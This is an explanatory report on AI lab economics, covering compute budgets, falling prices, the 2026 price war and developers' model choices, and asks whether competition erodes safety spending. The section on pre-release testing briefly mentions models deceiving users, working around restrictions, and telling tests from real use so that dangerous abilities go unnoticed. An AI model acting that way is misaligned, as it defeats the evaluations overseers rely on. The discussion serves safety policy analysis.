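# How competition from cheaper, faster AI models shapes developer release choices and safety investment

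## How AI laboratories earn money, spend computing power and release models

General-purpose AI models are programs that can handle many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising contracts. A few companies train the most capable ones, and they compete on what their models can do, on price, and on how soon the next model comes out. A given level of capability gets much cheaper within months of first appearing, and rivals usually match a new model soon. Many researchers and policymakers fear that this pressure pushes companies to release models early and skimp on safety. Others expect customers, recruits and the courts to reward safe products, in which case competition could increase safety effort. Much of the dispute depends on who pays these companies, how they use their chips, and what happens between the end of training and a public release.

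### Who sells to whom

A laboratory, or lab, is a company that trains its own general-purpose models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. An application developer is a person or company that uses a lab's model to build products, such as tools that draft legal letters or answer customers' complaints. The developer's software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, and the lab charges for the text sent and received. Switching to another lab's model can require changing only a few lines of code, though the developer then has to check that the product still works.

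Labs also sell directly to users, mostly through subscriptions to chat assistants and coding tools, so they compete with some of the developers who buy from them. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital, while most of OpenAI's comes from consumers.

Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab get theirs from their parent companies. The cloud companies also resell the labs' models and take a cut. Anthropic reportedly gives up about half of its gross margin on such sales, which came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. OpenAI used to receive 20% of what Microsoft earned by hosting its models, but it has received nothing since a renegotiation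 in April 2026. Anthropic rents chips from Google, even though Google's own lab competes with it directly.

### Tokens, tiers and copies

Labs charge for their models by the token, a piece of a word. They quote token prices per million tokens, and tokens the model writes usually cost several times more than tokens it reads. Token prices are easy to compare but can mislead, because buyers care about the cost per task, which includes failed attempts and checking. If a model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 400,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in four, a finished task costs $1.60 on average. A model that costs $5 per million tokens but uses 200,000 per attempt and nearly always succeeds costs about $1.00 per task.

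Each lab sells models in tiers, from small and cheap to large and expensive. Anthropic's Haiku, for example, is a small model, and its Opus is a large one. Small models also answer faster, which matters to developers whose users are waiting. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available from anyone at the time.

Most frontier models are closed, meaning that customers can send requests to them but don't get a copy. With an open-weight model, the lab publishes the parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. Any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, so the price of access tends to fall towards the cost of running it. After release, the lab can't recall the model or restore safeguards that someone has removed.

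Reaching a given capability costs followers less than it costs leaders. One reason is that followers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Followers can also read publications, study how a rival's model behaves, or learn from a rival's success that something is possible.

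This saves more when a leader spends a larger share of its budget on finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that copies a leader's findings should be able to skip many of the experiments and put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax's share was higher, at 22.6%, but Z.ai's was 12.3%, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its video models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so we can't tell from them how cheap catching up is.

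### Three uses for the same chips

Computing power, or compute, is a lab's largest expense, and the lab must divide it among three uses. The first is inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. The second is capability research, which covers the experiments, data generation and training runs that make the next model stronger. The third is safety research, in which researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended and to detect when they don't. Within limits, a lab can move chips from one use to another, but Epoch AI notes that when a cloud partner resells a lab's models, the lab may have no control over the chips that run them.

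Epoch AI has also broken down spending at three labs, from share prospectuses for the two Chinese companies and from press reports for Anthropic.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
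| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

All three spent more compute on research than on customers. Anthropic's column shows that the company had $1.8 billion left from $4.5 billion of revenue after paying to serve its customers, a gross margin of 40%. That was less than half of what it spent on research compute, and investors paid the difference. OpenAI's gap was wider. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs in 2025.

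Anthropic's finances then changed quickly. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, nearly twice the compute bill. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that bill still went to research and less than a third to serving customers. Serving would therefore have cost under $3 billion, or less than a fifth of revenue, compared with 60% the year before. The 2025 figures come from press reports and may classify costs differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change.

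Staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for all of 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

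Few labs publish their safety share, the part of their compute, money or staff that goes to safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed regular reporting of compute allocation.

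Any such number depends on how the lab separates safety work from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions better is safety work, but it also improves the product. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. They propose this rule to support pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A lab would move chips out of capability research and publish audited figures to prove it. In their hypothetical example, capability research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. This kind of pacing need not reduce a lab's current sales, though it would delay the next model.

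### From trained model to public release

Training has two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the lab refines it for particular tasks and teaches it how to respond to users. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, finds that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. A lab can therefore improve a model several times without repeating pre-training, the longest and most expensive phase, but it has to decide how much new testing each improved version needs.

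Safety testing usually begins inside the lab, often on unfinished versions of a model. Staff look for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user or working around a restriction. They also attack the model's safeguards to see whether clever wording can make it comply with requests it should refuse. The lab then compares the results with its safety framework, a public document that sets out which abilities require which precautions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and most such frameworks remain voluntary.

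Outside testers may examine the model next, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do unaided. Unless the law requires otherwise, the lab decides which testers get access, what kind and for how long. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

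If testing reveals a problem, the lab can retrain the model, hold it back or add safeguards. Common safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and using smaller models, called classifiers, to screen traffic for misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

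The lab writes up its tests and safeguards in a system card, which it normally publishes with the model. It also decides whether to release the model to everybody at once, to vetted customers first, or to nobody outside the company. It sets the price last, and has to account for the cost of running the model and what rivals charge.

Safety work continues after release. It includes alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what their developers intend, as well as testing, safeguards, and monitoring of how people use a model and what it does while running. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers, with large variation between kinds of work, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. Safety work can also delay training. OpenAI reported pausing reinforcement learning, a form of post-training by trial and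 reward, for two weeks on its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. The same amount of testing may also now provide less assurance. Bengio and colleagues warn that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release.

### How competition might reach the safety budget

The worry about competition is a hypothesis about cause and effect that starts with cheaper rivals. If another company offers the same capability for less, customers can leave, and the lab needs something better to sell. Epoch AI argues that the small lead of frontier models makes it hard to keep a market advantage with any fixed level of capability. As the release window, the months between a model's release and the arrival of a rival that matches it, gets shorter, the lab has less time to earn back its research costs. Rivals also push down its prices, which reduces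 its margins.

At that point a lab has to cut something, and it can't easily cut what it has already promised to its chip suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $800 billion, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Capability research produces the next model, so cutting it looks like conceding to rivals. A few weeks of testing, or a block of chips for alignment experiments, may look easier to give up. Competition becomes a race to the bottom when rivals each lower their safety effort for fear of losing to one that spends less, and a race to the top when they raise it because customers, recruits or the public reward it.

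This argument could fail at several steps. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Short release windows would produce this pattern, but so would customers moving to Anthropic's own newer models, with no rival involved. The claim about margins has less support so far, at least at this lab, because the cost of serving customers fell relative to revenue while competition was fierce. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026. Even a lab with thin margins might protect its safety budget if a public failure would harm it more than a late release.

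A lab's legal form might matter too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. But Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that the company will not slow its capability work unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that speeds up AI research.

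## How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Once several companies can supply a capability, its price falls quickly. Researchers estimate that it falls by anywhere from 18% to more than 99% a year, but much of that spread comes from comparing two different measures.

The price of a fixed level of capability is the lowest price at which anyone sells a model that reaches a given standard, such as a certain score on a science exam. It differs from the list price of a tier, which is what a lab charges for whichever model currently holds that place in its range. Labs replace the model in each tier every few months, so even a constant list price buys more capability over time.

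The price of the newest model and the price of a given capability can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*, but a developer who was happy with GPT-5.4's abilities had no reason to pay the new price. By contrast, VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* reports that Anthropic improved its Opus model while cutting the price from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens to $5 and $25.

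The cost per task can also rise while token prices stay the same. Opus 4.7 had the same token prices as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

### What the price studies found

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of matching well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored 53% at $0.12. The price fell 27-fold per year between those two models, and 40-fold per year on Epoch AI's trend line, which includes the models in between. Across all the benchmarks and score levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were the most recent, so they might not last.

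Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and October 2025. This captures the expense of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

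Here t is time in years and ε is the error. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for models with equal scores. The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since buyers looking for value would ignore the others.

The cost of achieving a given score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The decline was slower by almost a factor of two when every model was included. The average decline looked similar for software engineering, but that estimate is based on 21 prices from 19 models, and its error range includes no decline.

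The speed also depended on capability. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If that pattern holds, a lab's newest and most valuable capabilities get cheaper fastest. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running these benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and generated more text. A buyer who always wants the best result therefore saves little.

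List prices have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each of three tiers. On these fits, prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, 1.55 years for mid-tier models and 3.59 years for flagships.

A price with a half-life of h years falls to 2^(−1/h) of its starting level after one year. With a half-life of 1.10 years, it falls to 0.53 of that level, a drop of about 47%. A price that falls k-fold each year halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln k months, which is 3.6 months for a tenfold yearly fall.

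| Study and series | Fall per year | Price halves every |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixed capability* | | |
| Epoch AI, slowest trend | 9-fold (89%) | 3.8 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold (97.5%) | 2.3 months |
| Epoch AI, fastest trend | 900-fold (99.9%) | 1.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main range | 5-fold to 10-fold (80–90%) | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| *List price of a tier* | | |
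| Du, economy | 1.9-fold (47%) | 13 months |
| Du, mid-tier | 1.6-fold (36%) | 19 months |
| Du, flagship | 1.2-fold (18%) | 43 months |

Du's figures are rough. The fitted curves explain only 19% of the variation in economy prices, 31% in mid-tier prices and 3% in flagship prices. Du also defines the tiers by price, with mid-tier running from $0.50 to $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price falls below $0.50 moves into another tier, which hides part of the decline. Du's example of a mid-tier price path also starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is a flagship price under those cut-offs.

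The range from Gundlach and colleagues is the best guide for 2024 and 2025, because it accounts for token use and covers many more models per benchmark than Epoch AI's. If prices fall tenfold a year, rivals can sell the same capability for about a third of its original price after six months. To keep its revenue from that capability, a lab would have to sell about three times as much of it.

More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts the cost per task of its small model Luna at roughly 6% of what comparable frontier models cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. However, OpenAI chose the comparison and published it on the day it cut Luna's price.

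### Why prices fall

Researchers have measured better algorithms more directly than any other cause of the price decline. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, because these sell for close to their running cost. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they found that prices still fell about 3-fold a year. They attribute this to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including models that need fewer operations per token. One such design, mixture of experts, uses only part of a model for each token. Du gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold.

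AI models now do some of this engineering. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its GPT-5.6 models, rewrite the low-level programs that run the model on chips, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. OpenAI used Sol to balance the load across its machines as well (Willison, 2026).

The two academic studies disagree about the role of chips. Gundlach and colleagues treat cheaper hardware as a separate, real source of savings. Du attributes −0.9% of the cost reduction to hardware and 103.7% to a residual, which Du interprets as better software and model design. But the residual covers everything the measured inputs don't explain, which could include thinner profit margins, so Du's result is weak evidence that chips don't matter.

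Small models can now do work that once required large ones. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 scored 44% on a broad test of knowledge in 2021 at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 64% at $0.08. Neither study separates the effect of smaller size from the effect of better training, so part of the threefold algorithmic gain probably comes from models getting smaller.

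Caching means storing text that a model has already processed so that the model doesn't have to process it again. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model has already processed most of what it reads. Labs charge less for cached tokens. Willison records that OpenAI's discount was 90% for the GPT-5.6 models.

In September 2026, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same list price as Fable 5 but cut the price of cached text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that reading cached text makes up 96 to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens, so the cut would reduce their whole bill by 70 to 75%.

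That estimate looks high. When Anthropic later released Opus 5.5, it cut input and output prices by 20% and cached-read prices by 60%, and said the model cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. If both models use the same number of tokens, those figures imply that cached reads make up about half of a typical bill. Fable 5's prices were in the same proportions as Opus 5's, so the September cut would still have saved a similar customer nearly 40%. A comparison of input and output prices would miss that saving entirely.

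Distillation should lower prices too, because the resulting model can be small and cheap to run. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason the price of high scores falls so fast, but they didn't measure it.

There is a dispute over how much Chinese labs have gained from distilling American models. Anthropic has complained about MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude. It has also accused Alibaba of illicitly accessing its models, according to a story linked in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, but some people there still use its models. Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who reaches Claude through a virtual private network, pays through an intermediary, and switches to OpenAI's coding tool when Anthropic blocks his account.

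Du explains low Chinese costs differently, crediting DeepSeek's more economical design. DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.4 million to train and GPT-4.5 about $340 million, a 63-fold gap, even though Chinese and American labs paid about the same for each unit of computation. But GPT-4.5 was a far larger training run, and Du didn't test for distillation, which would also let a lab reach a given capability with less computation, so the comparison doesn't settle whether design explains the gap. Even if Anthropic is right about every exchange, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much worse the copying lab's model would have been without them.

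The last cause is thinner margins, though the evidence for it is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices in their data fell slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. Among models with mid-range science scores, closed models suddenly dropped in price while open-weight models did not, and the researchers suspect competition caused the drop.

Du also finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 launched at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4. Du dates the start of competition-driven pricing to that month, but both models were also technical advances, so either competition or technical progress could explain the timing. Du's better example of competition is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that launched at $0.55 when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. At least some of o1's price was probably margin, though R1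 may also have been cheaper to run.

### The price war of 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a small open-weight model that cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At the time, the large American labs charged premium prices for their top models. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as less than half the price of the earlier Mythos Preview.

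Woolf lists the price changes from late June to the end of September in order. The November prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 (introductory price) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
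| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol (temporary promotion) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
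| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| By late November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |

The first large cut came on July 30, when OpenAI lowered the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra, its mid-range model, by 20%. It left Sol's price unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that such cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks.

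Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Sonnet 5 once its introductory offer ended, but on August 10 it made the lower price permanent. The same month, Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, according to 央视财经's *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (2026), a report from the finance channel of China's state broadcaster. OpenAI then discounted Sol for an initial three months.

On September 22 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much per input or output token. GPT-6 Sol cost half its predecessor's promotional price. Woolf found its performance disappointing, but a week later OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which he rates as comparable to the much more expensive Astra.

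By November, price cuts had reached the top tier. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40, a fifth less than their predecessors.

Prices fell most in the cheapest tier. Between June and September, Luna's input price fell 90% and its output price 92%. At Du's half-life for economy models, prices would have fallen about 15% in three months. Sol's input price fell 60% over the same period, and top-tier list prices fell only 20% by November. Including cached reads narrows that gap, since Anthropic's price for them fell from $1.00 with Fable 5 to $0.20 with Fable 5.2.

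The average price customers pay has also fallen. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many labs' models, in which the average cost per token dropped to 43% of its April level. Some of that drop may come from customers moving to cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

### Chinese competition or lower costs?

The labs attributed the price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI said in July that it was passing on savings from its engineering work. Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar explanations in September, with OpenAI crediting improvements in caching and in running its models. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5. Reporters pointed to competition instead. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) described American companies competing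 with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers who had become wary of their AI bills.

The savings OpenAI has quantified are much too small to explain Luna's 80% price cut. A 20% lower serving cost and a 15% gain in token generation would together reduce the cost by about 30%, assuming that both apply to Luna and don't overlap. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements, but it had made most of those before it set Luna's price in June. Terra's price fell by 20% on the same day as Luna's, which is about what the reported savings would support.

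Luna was also the model most exposed to Chinese competition. At launch it cost seven times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash for input and 21 times as much for output. The cut reduced those multiples to 1.4 and about four. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the announcement, and Woolf notes that at the old price Luna would have lost to another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most likely, OpenAI had been earning a wide margin on Luna and gave up much of it to stay competitive with DeepSeek.

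Chinese models explain less of the price changes among more expensive models. Four weeks after Opus 5 came out, an August promotion cut Sol's output price from above Opus 5's to below it. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's ratio of cached to ordinary input prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two companies' top models had identical list prices in September and again in November. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been watching each other's prices. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit.

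Lower costs probably made those cuts affordable. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent less than a fifth of its revenue on serving customers, so it had room to lower prices without selling at a loss. Neither company publishes what each model costs to serve, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Opus or Sol cuts came out of margins. The difference matters for safety budgets because a price cut that only passes on a saving leaves a lab with the same profit per token as before.

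### How far open-weight models trail

By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the leading closed ones. A more exact figure is hard to justify. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the lag at a few months, but they relied on work from 2024, which predates every model in the price war.

The gap also varies with the task. Liu wrote in August that three recent Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, were approaching Claude's performance on multiple tasks, while Fable 5 still led several rankings. A Los Angeles entrepreneur who runs GLM-5.2 on his own server told Liu that it performed as well as Claude on around 70% of his daily work. The user in Chengdu still found Claude better at complex coding.

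GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens at the time, against $10 for Sonnet 5. On tasks the two models do equally well, a closed lab has to justify charging more than double the price. It can still charge more for harder tasks, but only until an open-weight model can do those too.

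## How application developers choose between cheap and costly models

A cheap model saves a developer money only if it finishes enough tasks without too much supervision, so the choice can depend on what it costs to check the model's work.

### The cost of a finished task

In a hypothetical example, model A costs $4 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while model B costs $0.50 and succeeds 60% of the time. Someone checks each result at a cost of k dollars, and the model tries again if the result is wrong. If every attempt has the same chance of success, A needs 1/0.9 attempts on average and B needs 1/0.6. The expected cost of a finished task is then (4 + k)/0.9 with A and (0.5 + k)/0.6 with B.

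| Cost of each check (k) | Finished task with A | Finished task with B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.44 | $0.83 |
| $2 | $6.67 | $4.17 |
| $6.50 | $11.67 | $11.67 |
| $20 | $26.67 | $34.17 |

The cheaper model, B, is the better choice as long as checking an output costs less than $6.50, which is six and a half minutes of work for someone paid $60 an hour. B is therefore better when an automatic test can check the output for a few cents, while the costlier model, A, is better when a lawyer has to read a draft contract.

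More generally, if an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and A is the more reliable model, the two cost the same when

k = (p_B · c_A − p_A · c_B) / (p_A − p_B)

Halving A's price lowers this break-even point from $6.50 to $2.50. Making B free raises it only to $8, because B still fails more often and someone has to check each failure. On these numbers, the costly model gains more work from a price cut than the cheap one does.

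Some developers don't check the model's answers. If a wrong answer costs the developer d dollars, an unchecked attempt costs an average of 4 + 0.1d dollars with A and 0.5 + 0.4d dollars with B, so B is cheaper only if a wrong answer costs less than $11.67.

When two models are equally reliable, checking costs the same for both, so a developer saves money by choosing the cheaper one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this saving in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, which compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. These comparisons leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed, so they show the saving only on work that a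 cheap model can already do.

The success rate is the hardest number to find, and published test scores are a poor guide to it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, gives an example in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. A developer who looked only at the science scores would expect to lose almost nothing by choosing the cheaper model. The safest approach is to run both models on a sample of the product's own tasks.

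### What speed is worth

Delay matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. Each step can start only after the previous one finishes. If an agent makes 200 calls in a row and each takes six seconds, the task takes 20 minutes. A service 2.5 times as fast would finish in eight minutes. For someone who earns $60 an hour and can't do other work while waiting, the 12 minutes saved are worth $12.

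In February 2026 Anthropic began selling a faster version of Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price. Willison noted that Anthropic said it was 2.5 times as fast. If an agent's run normally costs $4 and the fast version saves $12 worth of waiting, it isn't worth the extra $20. The premium has since shrunk. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* lists the fast version of Opus 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the ordinary price. With the same speed-up, the run would cost only $4 more and still save $12 worth of waiting. The actual saving would be somewhat smaller, since a faster model doesn't speed up the tools it uses, such as a long set of software tests.

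The choice also depends on whether someone is waiting for the result. For a job that runs overnight, the developer can use a slower, cheaper service. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian and Stevens, 2026) found that business use of AI tokens holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as ordinary company card spending does. Agents that worked around the clock without people would produce a flatter pattern. A person therefore probably starts or supervises most of this work, although they may well do something else while the agent runs.

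### Routing and switching

The formula assumes that a model's failures are random, but models often fail at the same tasks every time. Suppose B can always do 60% of the tasks and can never do the rest. Retrying B is useless, so the developer should send its failures to A. If each check costs $2, B's attempt at each task costs $2.50 including the check, and the 40% of tasks that go on to A cost another $6.67 each. The average is $5.17 per task, compared with $6.67 for using A alone. If the developer could recognise the hard tasks in advance and send them straight to A, the average would fall to $4.17.

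Routing means choosing a cheap or costly model for each request. The router can be a fixed rule, such as sending billing questions to a small model and code changes to a large one, or a small model that estimates how hard each request is. The main risk is that the router sends a hard task to the cheap model and nobody notices the bad answer. A cruder approach is to make a cheaper model the default for all staff. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp reports hearing from businesses that had done this because they found the cheaper models good enough.

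Companies such as OpenRouter make it easier to route requests to different models by offering hundreds of them through one connection. When developers switch models, checking a finished product takes the most time, because its instructions and tests may depend on one model's behavior.

Switching models in the middle of a task costs extra because the new model has no cached copy of the conversation and has to process all of it at the full price. Suppose an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of text with Fable 5.2 and the developer moves it to GPT-6.1 Sol. At list prices, processing the conversation with Sol costs $0.40 the first time and $0.02 at each later step, compared with $0.04 at every step with Fable. Counting only input costs, the switch breaks even after 19 steps. Anthropic also charges customers who turn on fast mode partway through a conversation the full uncached price for everything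 so far, and advises them to turn it on at the start.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter and found that most groups of new users left a model quickly, but about 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month. The researchers think these models were the first to solve certain problems, and that users then built their systems around them. That would give a lab a reason to release first even if rivals soon caught up. The data can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers saw only records of requests and not their contents, and the early users may simply have been more committed. Users of DeepSeek's models sometimes left and came back a few months later, which suggests that switching was easy for them.

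### What developers actually buy

The two largest public datasets seem to contradict each other. Cheap open-weight models have taken most of the traffic on OpenRouter, but OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate among American businesses that use the payments company Ramp.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that by April of that year, Chinese labs with open-weight models accounted for more than half of the volume it tracked. A later count in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* gives open-weight models 69.1% of tokens. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash became the most used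 model on the platform in September, after its traffic rose 172% in a week.

Token counts overstate how much business the closed labs have lost. Codesota notes that premium labs' tokens can cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If closed labs supply 31% of tokens at ten times the price of the rest, they still collect about 82% of the revenue.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since people who never intend to switch models have little reason to use it. The data leave out developers who buy directly from a lab or through a large cloud company, and companies that run models on their own machines. They do cover many countries, and more than half of the usage comes from outside the United States.

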